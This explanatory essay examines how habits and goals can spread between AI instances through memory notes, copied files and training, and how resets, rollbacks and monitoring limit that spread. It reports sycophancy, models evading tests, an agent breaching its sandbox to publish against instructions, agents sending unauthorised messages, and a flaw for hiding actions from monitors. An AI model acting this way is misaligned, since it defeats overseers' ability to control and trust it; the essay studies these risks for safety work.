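Together these features produce what Godfrey-Smith calls the de-Darwinization of cells. Boudry and Friederich write that the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the term to human culture. People once changed languages, laws and musical instruments mostly without a plan, but now codify and redesign them.

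In a fleet, the weights resemble the germ line and the instances resemble body cells. Only the developer changes the weights. Starting every instance from the same weights is a stricter bottleneck than growing a body from a single cell, because the copies don't mutate as they multiply. Software that monitors instances and stops the ones that misbehave serves as policing. If instances also share one prompt and leave nothing behind, selection among them has no lasting effect.

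### Where the comparison breaks down

Memory lets an instance leave a note for later instances to read without changing the weights, which correspond to the germ line. A body cell ordinarily passes on what happens to it only to its descendants, which die with the body. The closest biological comparison may be a contagious cancer. One facial tumour of Tasmanian devils spreads when the animals bite each other, so its cells have long outlived the animal in which they arose. A note that engineers copy from project to project similarly outlives the session that produced it.

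Training on a fleet's transcripts can also carry habits from instances back to the weights, as may have happened with OpenAI's message boards. The equivalent in an animal would be liver cells regularly changing the genes in its eggs.

Selection among animals has refined the restraints on their cells over hundreds of millions of years, because animals with poor restraints had fewer offspring. Engineers design the restraints on a fleet of AI instances, and they may discover a gap only after something has gone wrong. But they can close it in an afternoon, whereas evolution takes many generations.

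Finally, an operator may use instances of the same model to check the others' work. This is cheap, but the checkers could share the workers' weaknesses. If one instance reads a note and concludes that skipping a test is reasonable, the instance that reviews the note may conclude the same. Using a different model, fixed rules or a human reviewer would make a repeat of the mistake less likely.

### Selecting for what reviewers miss

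Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put those systems at a reproductive disadvantage. But developers can only remove what they notice, so removal favours the versions of a harmful trait that are hardest to detect.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 folders contain a note that leads instances to skip slow tests, and engineers copy these folders 1.1 times as often as other folders because the projects finish sooner. Half the notes plainly say to skip slow tests, and the other half give vague advice about saving time. In each cycle, reviewers delete the note from 30 percent of the copies with plain wording but from only 3 percent of those with vague wording.

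Relative to a folder that never had the note, the plain version changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 per cycle, and the vague version by 1.1 × 0.97 = 1.067. After ten cycles, about 3 folders have the plain version and 88 have the vague version. The reviewers would see the obvious cases almost disappear, although the number of folders with the habit has fallen only from 100 to 91.

Control could also have succeeded in this example. If reviewers had caught 12 percent of the vague notes, both versions would have declined, because a loss rate of about 9 percent is enough to stop a note with this advantage. Reviewers don't have to be perfect to stop weak selection, but they must catch enough of the version they find hardest to notice.

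Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They argue that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument may be circular. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

Their reply rebuts the claim that selection must create schemers, but no instance in the folder example hides anything on purpose. The notes become harder to detect only because the reviewers delete the obvious ones.

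### Two models of imperfect tests

Jonathan Eicher's *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (April 2026) studies this problem in populations of whole models. Each belief a model holds has an alignment signal, a, which affects the model's test score, and a true value, v, which represents the belief's effect in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if a is positive and v is negative, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

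The correlation between the two values, ρ, measures how well the test tracks what matters. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

At a correlation of 0.8, about 10 percent of all beliefs have a positive signal but are harmful. Since only half of all beliefs have a positive signal, about 20 percent of those that do are harmful. A test can therefore be quite accurate overall and still approve many bad beliefs.

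Eicher used the test scores as fitness and ran each setting 50 times. When the scores were unrelated to true value, deceptive beliefs ended at 35 percent on average, up from an expected 25 percent. When the scores correlated perfectly with true value, none remained. Selecting more strongly mostly made the population settle sooner. The final share hardly changed, staying between 19 and 21 percent, so stronger selection was a poor substitute for a better test.

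A later version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied only 10 percent of the starting beliefs, 32 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. This probably exaggerates the increase, because the neutral cluster is centred only slightly above zero on both scales and some of its beliefs may also have counted as deceptive from the start.

Eicher then let the evaluators respond. Retargeting the test at common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.060. Making the evaluators gradually better at recognising true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no clear change in test scores.

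Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. But the simulation didn't test the measures in pairs, so it can't show that all three are necessary. It also represents beliefs as abstract numbers, most of which affect the score independently of each other.

If we treat memory notes as the beliefs, the model suggests that an operator should try to find out which notes lead to good work before copying the best-rated folders more aggressively. This is an application of the model, whose percentages don't carry over to memory notes.

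Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. Since programs may redesign themselves completely in one generation, Harris represents the possible histories as a branching tree in which no program returns to an earlier design. Human control over fitness doesn't guarantee progress in this model, because each program might design a slightly worse successor until fitness falls towards zero.

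Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only exact copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, he proves that the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that its programs can reach. He then divides fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the human evaluators. Harris assumes that the two parts add together and evolve independently. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 2. The maximum total is 12, but a fully capable, honest program reaches only 10. Since the average must approach 12, the population eventually becomes as capable and as deceptive as possible, even though people control all the computing power.

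The theorem describes where the population ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. If deception adds little to fitness, this could take hundreds of generations. The result also depends on the assumption of independence, because if deception took resources away from real work, the most successful programs might use less of it. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in how people respond to them.

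An operator can do something close to locking in a fleet by freezing a successful folder as a read-only template. This protects useful notes from later rewriting, but it also protects any notes the reviewer was wrong to trust. Because the instances share weights, notes can improve real performance only so far. Once most folders contain the useful notes, the remaining selection could therefore depend more on how good the work looks.

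Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results instead of human judgment. This would remove the specific reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit a badly designed test. The remedy has limits, since the token market's payment rule was objective and still favoured agents that were usually wrong.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria had the same problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves in a simulated world. Ofria wanted to prevent the organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so his software measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

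Replication speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' replication, and in response to the change they evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. Some passed the test by chance and then replicated faster in the main environment.

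Random mutation and selection produced this result even though none of these programs could understand that someone was testing them. Selection alone is less likely to produce it in a fleet's notes, which go through far fewer rounds of copying, but a language model might recognise a test and write down how to pass it in a single step.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication speed along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that became faster than its ancestors. An operator could do something similar with the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose. As well as reviewing each folder when engineers copy it, the operator would measure how often instances skip tests or ask for longer runs during real work, and compare each folder with the ones it came from. This would reveal a gradual increase in either behavior along one lineage, even if every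 copy had passed its review.

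## Rollbacks, resets and retirements: what they remove and what survives

With lineage records, an operator can find and delete one bad line of folders, but the same habit may be in folders that nobody has measured. The operator can instead reset the whole fleet by replacing every memory file with a clean version, which works even if nobody has recognised the harmful note. But a reset also deletes every useful note that instances have written since someone saved the clean version, so operators won't want to do it often.

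### How much has to escape

In the earlier example of 1,000 memory files, engineers copied files with the extension note 1.1 times as often as the rest, and the note took about 73 cycles to go from one file to half of them. If the operator replaces all the files with clean ones every 20 cycles, a note that starts in one file reaches only about seven files, or 0.7 percent, before the reset removes it, because the ratio of files with the note to files without it grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, over 20 cycles of perfect copying.

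In practice, some files may escape. The operator may not know about a backup, or an instance that is still running may write its old notes back into a folder after the reset. If a share e of the files with the note escapes, and clean files replace the others, a rare note persists only if

e × 1.1²⁰ > 1

so about 15 percent of its carriers must escape. If 10 percent escape, the note loses about a third of its files from one reset to the next. If 20 percent escape, it gains about a third. Even then it can't take over, because each reset still removes four-fifths of the carriers. It would eventually alternate between about 30 percent of files just before a reset and 6 percent just after.

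The table shows the share of carriers that must escape for other copying advantages and other intervals between resets.

| Copying advantage | Reset every 10 cycles | Every 20 cycles | Every 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 91% | 82% | 61% |
| 10 percent | 39% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 50 percent | 1.7% | 0.03% | Practically none |

These figures assume perfect copying. If 5 percent of copies lose the note in each cycle, a note with a 10 percent advantage grows only 2.4-fold in 20 cycles, and 41 percent of its carriers must escape. The note can also be lost by chance. If seven files have it and each has a 15 percent chance of escaping, there is about a one in three chance that none does.

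The countermeasures Redwood Research proposes include periodically deleting memory and keeping several independent memory banks. If engineers copied files only within ten separate groups of 100 instances, a note that arose in one group could spread to at most a tenth of the fleet.

Resets do much less against a note that the model tends to write anyway. Even if no copy of it survived the last reset and engineers don't favor files that contain it, the note will spread. If 1 percent of the files without the note gain it in each cycle, about 18 percent of all files will have it after 20 cycles.

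### Unequal escape and contaminated backups

Files with the note may escape a reset more often than others, because the note leads instances to ask for longer runs. Those instances are more likely to be running during a reset and to write their old notes back afterwards. If 20 percent of files with the note escaped but only 5 percent of the others did, the number of files with the note would grow by a third from one reset to the next, whereas an operator who knew only the overall escape rate would expect it to fall by two-thirds.

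The result also depends on what replaces the wiped files. If the operator deletes them and engineers refill the fleet by copying the survivors, each reset quadruples the ratio of files with the note to files without it. One reset would raise a note's share from 10 percent of files to 31 percent. A 10 percent copying advantage would take 14 or 15 cycles to produce the same increase. The reset would then favor the note in the way an antibiotic favors resistant bacteria.

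A rollback has a different weakness, because the saved version of the fleet that it restores may already contain the note. Suppose the operator always restores the same snapshot of all 1,000 files, ten of which contain the note. Each round of 20 cycles then starts with the note in 1 percent of files and ends with it in 6.4 percent. The rollbacks keep the note from spreading further but never remove it.

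Recent backups undo less of the note's spread. If the operator rolls the fleet back by only five cycles each time, the growth from the other 15 remains, and the note reaches half the files after about 93 cycles instead of 73. The worst case is restoring every file from one template that happens to contain the note, which puts it in all 1,000 files at once.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

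OpenAI had trained the flattery into the weights, so every instance that ran on the update had it from the start rather than picking it up from another instance. Restoring the old weights removed the cause.

OpenAI reports no change to users' conversations or memories, so anyone who returned to a chat from that weekend would have given the restored model a history full of flattering replies. The company had seen cases in which stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The old replies may not have influenced the model for long. In the experiments with long dialogues, models drifted back towards their default behaviour even when their prompts told them to play a character.

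This rollback may also be a real case of restoring a version that already had a problem. Reports of the spiral personas rose sharply at the start of April, just after an update on 27 March. OpenAI presumably restored the March version, so there was no reason to expect the rollback to affect those personas.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after users protested. It retired the model permanently on 13 February 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be about 190,000 people if ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, the estimate Adele Lopez used for 2025.

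When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and other models from ChatGPT, it withdrew the weights but kept the text, which is almost the opposite of a memory wipe. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations and projects continue on GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with a user's own instructions, move automatically to the closest successor. A persona's prompt and history therefore passed intact to models that might play it differently.

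Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API). But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, before the spiral personas became common. In *ChatGPT-4o is going away on February 13*, TechRadar's reviewer tried 4o-Revival, a third-party site with its own memory and personal instructions, and found that it felt like using the old model. Such a site can offer the original weights only while OpenAI sells access to them.

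Users disagreed about whether a persona could survive without those weights. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or friend. One post asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o and so "keep the soul". Other users think of the companion as separate from the model it speaks through. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes how people try to move a companion's "essence" to another platform by saving character descriptions, chat logs, personality prompts and snapshots of its memory.

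In *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8*, a user named Rob (SuddenFrosting951) explains how he moved his companion, Lani, from ChatGPT to Claude. He copied out ChatGPT's stored memories, sorted them into text files, and loaded the files into Claude along with Lani's instructions. If the new version sounds wrong, he advises uploading five to ten samples of the companion's old replies as a style to imitate.

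Rob also suggests testing which channel matters by turning off all memory, loading only the companion's instructions and starting a new chat. If the companion still sounds right, its history probably isn't needed. This resembles the recognition test on GPT-4o, though here the user judging the companion knows which version he is talking to.

Rob's copies of Lani were close but never exact. Claude Sonnet 4 did things all the time that GPT-4o had done only occasionally. Claude and Gemini began to call him "Darling", and at first Claude often objected that it wasn't Lani. Grok invented answers about the couple's past when he gave it 500 kilobytes of files. Rob added instructions to stop Claude's objections and to keep Gemini from calling him "Darling". A user who remembers the original can correct some changes like these. In the telephone chains, nobody compared the latest version with the original,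 so the model's own habits gradually took over.

Developers encourage milder forms of the same practice. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends memory, search of past chats and custom instructions for carrying a preferred style over to a new model. Users can also ask Claude to read conversations they enjoyed and write instructions for itself. The new instance then inherits a summary of the old one's style, which may lose detail as rewritten text usually does.

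It's unclear how many people moved their companions. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model sort them by subject. Alternatives and migration were the main subject of only 2.3 percent of the posts that the model could interpret. But people who use that hashtag want OpenAI to keep 4o, so those who moved elsewhere would rarely appear in the sample.

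The temporary return of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows how a trait can help its carriers survive withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that users may fight the withdrawal of a model that responds well to their emotions. GPT-4o's return restored weights that all its instances shared, so it didn't favour one kind of instance over another. But user attachment could favour some personas over others on the same model, if users are more likely to save the text of personas they are attached to.

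### Old notes and new weights

When a developer replaces the weights but leaves the notes, the effect of the notes depends partly on how the new model reads them. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so the models couldn't know them from training. Each model stored the histories both as free-form notes and as entries in a fixed format, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. It then answered the questions from its own store and from the other model's.

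When entries had a fixed format, it made almost no difference which model had written them. With notes, Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when it used Qwen's store, and Qwen's fell by 13.3 points when it used Llama's. The quality of the notes probably explains much of this. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the evidence needed for the answers, and Llama's kept 64.5 percent. A model can therefore gain from inheriting notes that are better than its own.

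Goyal and Ray traced 80 percent of the notes' shortfall in accuracy to information that went missing when a model first wrote them. When they asked models to repair inherited notes without the original history, accuracy stayed below 90 percent of what the new model achieved with its own notes in all 48 cases. Repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction when the models had the original history.

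When an operator cleans up a fleet's memory, the old transcripts are the best material for rebuilding useful notes, but they also contain whatever led instances to write harmful notes.

The experiment measured memory for facts, not habits or personas, and the two models came from different companies. A successor from the same developer may interpret old notes more like its predecessor did. Still, the results give little reason to expect that replacing a model's weights will erase what is stored in its memory.

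### The pauses of 2026

A pause stops instances but doesn't necessarily remove anything they would pass on. If engineers who copy files every day stop for 11 days, the extension note loses 11 cycles of growth, but it is in as many files when they resume as when they stopped.

OpenAI paused work with its models several times in 2026, for different reasons. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case, in which an internal model that could work alone for very long periods kept looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained it to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that can halt a session. When OpenAI restored limited access, the model's weights had changed and the monitor was in place. The paper doesn't mention deleting files from the earlier sessions.

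The clearest reset of a text channel was accidental. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' first message board was in Artifactory, a store for software packages, which crashed in early July because the agents used it so heavily. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), security staff then rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. An internal team had seen some of this activity in late May, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

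The reset cleared the board but left the weights and the impossible tasks unchanged, and agents had set up a new board by 8 July. The agent behind the main new board knew of no earlier one. In terms of the model above, few messages seem to have escaped the reset, but instances often wrote new ones. Clearing the text gained OpenAI a few days at most. After discovering the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model responsible for most of it, so that model's instances could no longer write such messages.

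OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a restricted way to run code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, engineers removed potentially vulnerable shared services and isolated the workloads more strictly. Removing services and isolating workloads does more to prevent inheritance than the pause does, because it closes routes that the next instances could have used.

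Another pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found software flaws and ways to communicate across the barriers between them, and that OpenAI then fixed these problems.

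Outsiders have only partly checked the new barriers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, which found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

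### Copies that a developer can't recall

A developer can't delete files that users keep themselves. If OpenAI had erased every memory in ChatGPT, Rob would still have had Lani's instructions and history on his own computer. Businesses and third-party services also keep their own prompts and memory folders. A developer can refuse to run its model on such files if it can recognise them, but it can't stop someone from loading them into another company's model.

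Shared code repositories are also hard to clear. The long-running model at OpenAI took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest rules called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could make one.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, that all cite it. One came from Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, which read the submission and used its ideas. Contestants presumably copied the method because it worked, so its spread did depend on its content. But they copied a training technique, not the habit of escaping from sandboxes.

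Public web text can bring a trait back after a reset because a fresh instance may read the same pages again. Redwood Research treats the period when xAI's model Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of a trait spreading through the internet. The example is weaker evidence of selection among instances, because posts that all the instances read work like a shared prompt. But clearing the instances' contexts wouldn't help while the posts were still up.

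A developer also can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running them. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because it ran only on servers that OpenAI or its partners controlled. Goyal and Ray, however, used their own fixed copies of Llama and Qwen. A person with such a copy and an old memory folder can restart an instance with everything it would normally inherit.

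### From transcripts into new weights

Training can carry an instance's habits into the next weights even if someone has deleted its notes. A developer collects transcripts, keeps some as examples, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar text. Any habit common in the chosen examples then becomes more likely in every new instance, including those that start with an empty memory.

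Wiping the files would not remove a habit that the next model had already learned in training, as the extension note shows. In the earlier version of the example in which instances sometimes ignored the note, it was in 10 percent of files, and 12.5 percent of all instances asked for more time. Instances without the note asked 5 percent of the time. Suppose the developer trains the next model on unfiltered transcripts from this fleet, the model imitates them perfectly, and the operator then wipes every file. About 12.5 percent of instances would still ask for more time, although selection would have nothing left to act on because the files would no longer differ.

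OpenAI says that after a model's initial training, it fine-tunes the model on good responses "written by humans or existing models", then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. It doesn't say whether the existing models' responses come from customers' conversations. The April 2025 update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Those clicks are a form of selection among replies. Users approved of some of the replies they saw from many instances, and training made the whole model more likely to produce similar ones. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the new signal had helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. If so, one update turned the preferences of individual users into a trait of every instance, far faster than any note could spread by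 copying.

The July incident suggests that training can also strengthen habits that nobody approved. OpenAI later found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly sent each other unauthorised messages and tried to probe the test environment. The run had reinforced the probing. OpenAI believes the messages began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks, and they also did so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

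What an instance can pass on to its successors depends on the kind of training. Redwood Research distinguishes online training on recent conversations and code, which could work as a kind of memory, from reinforcement learning on human feedback. With human feedback, people decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour, so an instance could send a message to its successors only by gaming the training. Even then, it is unclear how well the instance could convey anything specific.

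*Heirloom* (2026) describes a method that deliberately carries traits from one set of weights to another on phones that hold an adapter trained for one user. When the manufacturer replaces the main model, the phone first runs the old personal model on a set of prompts and stores its outputs. It then unloads the old model, trains an adapter for the new main model to reproduce those outputs, and deletes the stored outputs.

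After this procedure, the phone has neither the old weights nor the text that carried over the user's preferences, but the new model has learned from both. Each phone also has its own adapter, so differences between users can last through many generations of the main model. To remove a trait from such a fleet, a developer would have to reset the adapters too.

### Whether risk reports should cover spread during deployment

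Before releasing a model, AI companies usually test it for harmful aims, and some publish the results in a system card or risk report. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that these tests can miss an important danger. A model could behave well in nearly every test and then adopt a harmful long-term goal during an unusually ambitious real task. An instance with such a goal would have a reason to pass it on.

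The post describes several ways an instance could influence other instances. It might leave its goal in a shared codebase, where later instances would find it and continue working toward it. A more capable instance might start an unauthorised deployment inside the company and use it to alter other instances' memory files and system prompts. It might also tamper with the servers to change how the model computes its answers, which resetting the memory files would not undo.

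Redwood thinks that spread during deployment could become dangerous sooner than scheming that arises in training. A model that schemes from the start has to hide its aims through most of its training and testing. If the aims appear only after release, tests done before then may find nothing.

The post calls this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developer, but "still quite unlikely right now". Current models are too unreliable, too poor at long-term planning and too easy to catch.

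Redwood also checked what companies had published about the problem. The risk report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos discusses it in section 5.5.3. Anthropic's main reason for not being worried was that Mythos couldn't carry out a long secret plan without someone noticing fairly soon. Redwood largely agrees, but points out that the later sections on overall risk don't mention the problem again. The system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 don't discuss it. Meta's report on Muse Spark estimates the overall risk of losing control of the model, but leaves out spread between instances. The review doesn't cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

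A company could reply that earlier models never spread their aims in this way, so a slightly better one probably won't either. Redwood considers this reasonable when the deployments are similar, but expects it to become less convincing as models get better at hacking and planning. This reply is harder for OpenAI to make after the July incident, because one of the four problems the company identified was that agents had adopted goals from one another. But those agents were in a test with reduced safeguards and wrote openly about what they were doing, and most were trying to pass the test rather than gain lasting influence.

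Redwood Research wants risk reports to treat the spread of harmful aims between instances as a separate danger, and to address whether a model's motives will stay the same throughout its deployment. One way to check would be to repeat the pre-release tests periodically on instances with real, accumulated memories. This would be expensive, and the testers may already be busy with the next model by then.
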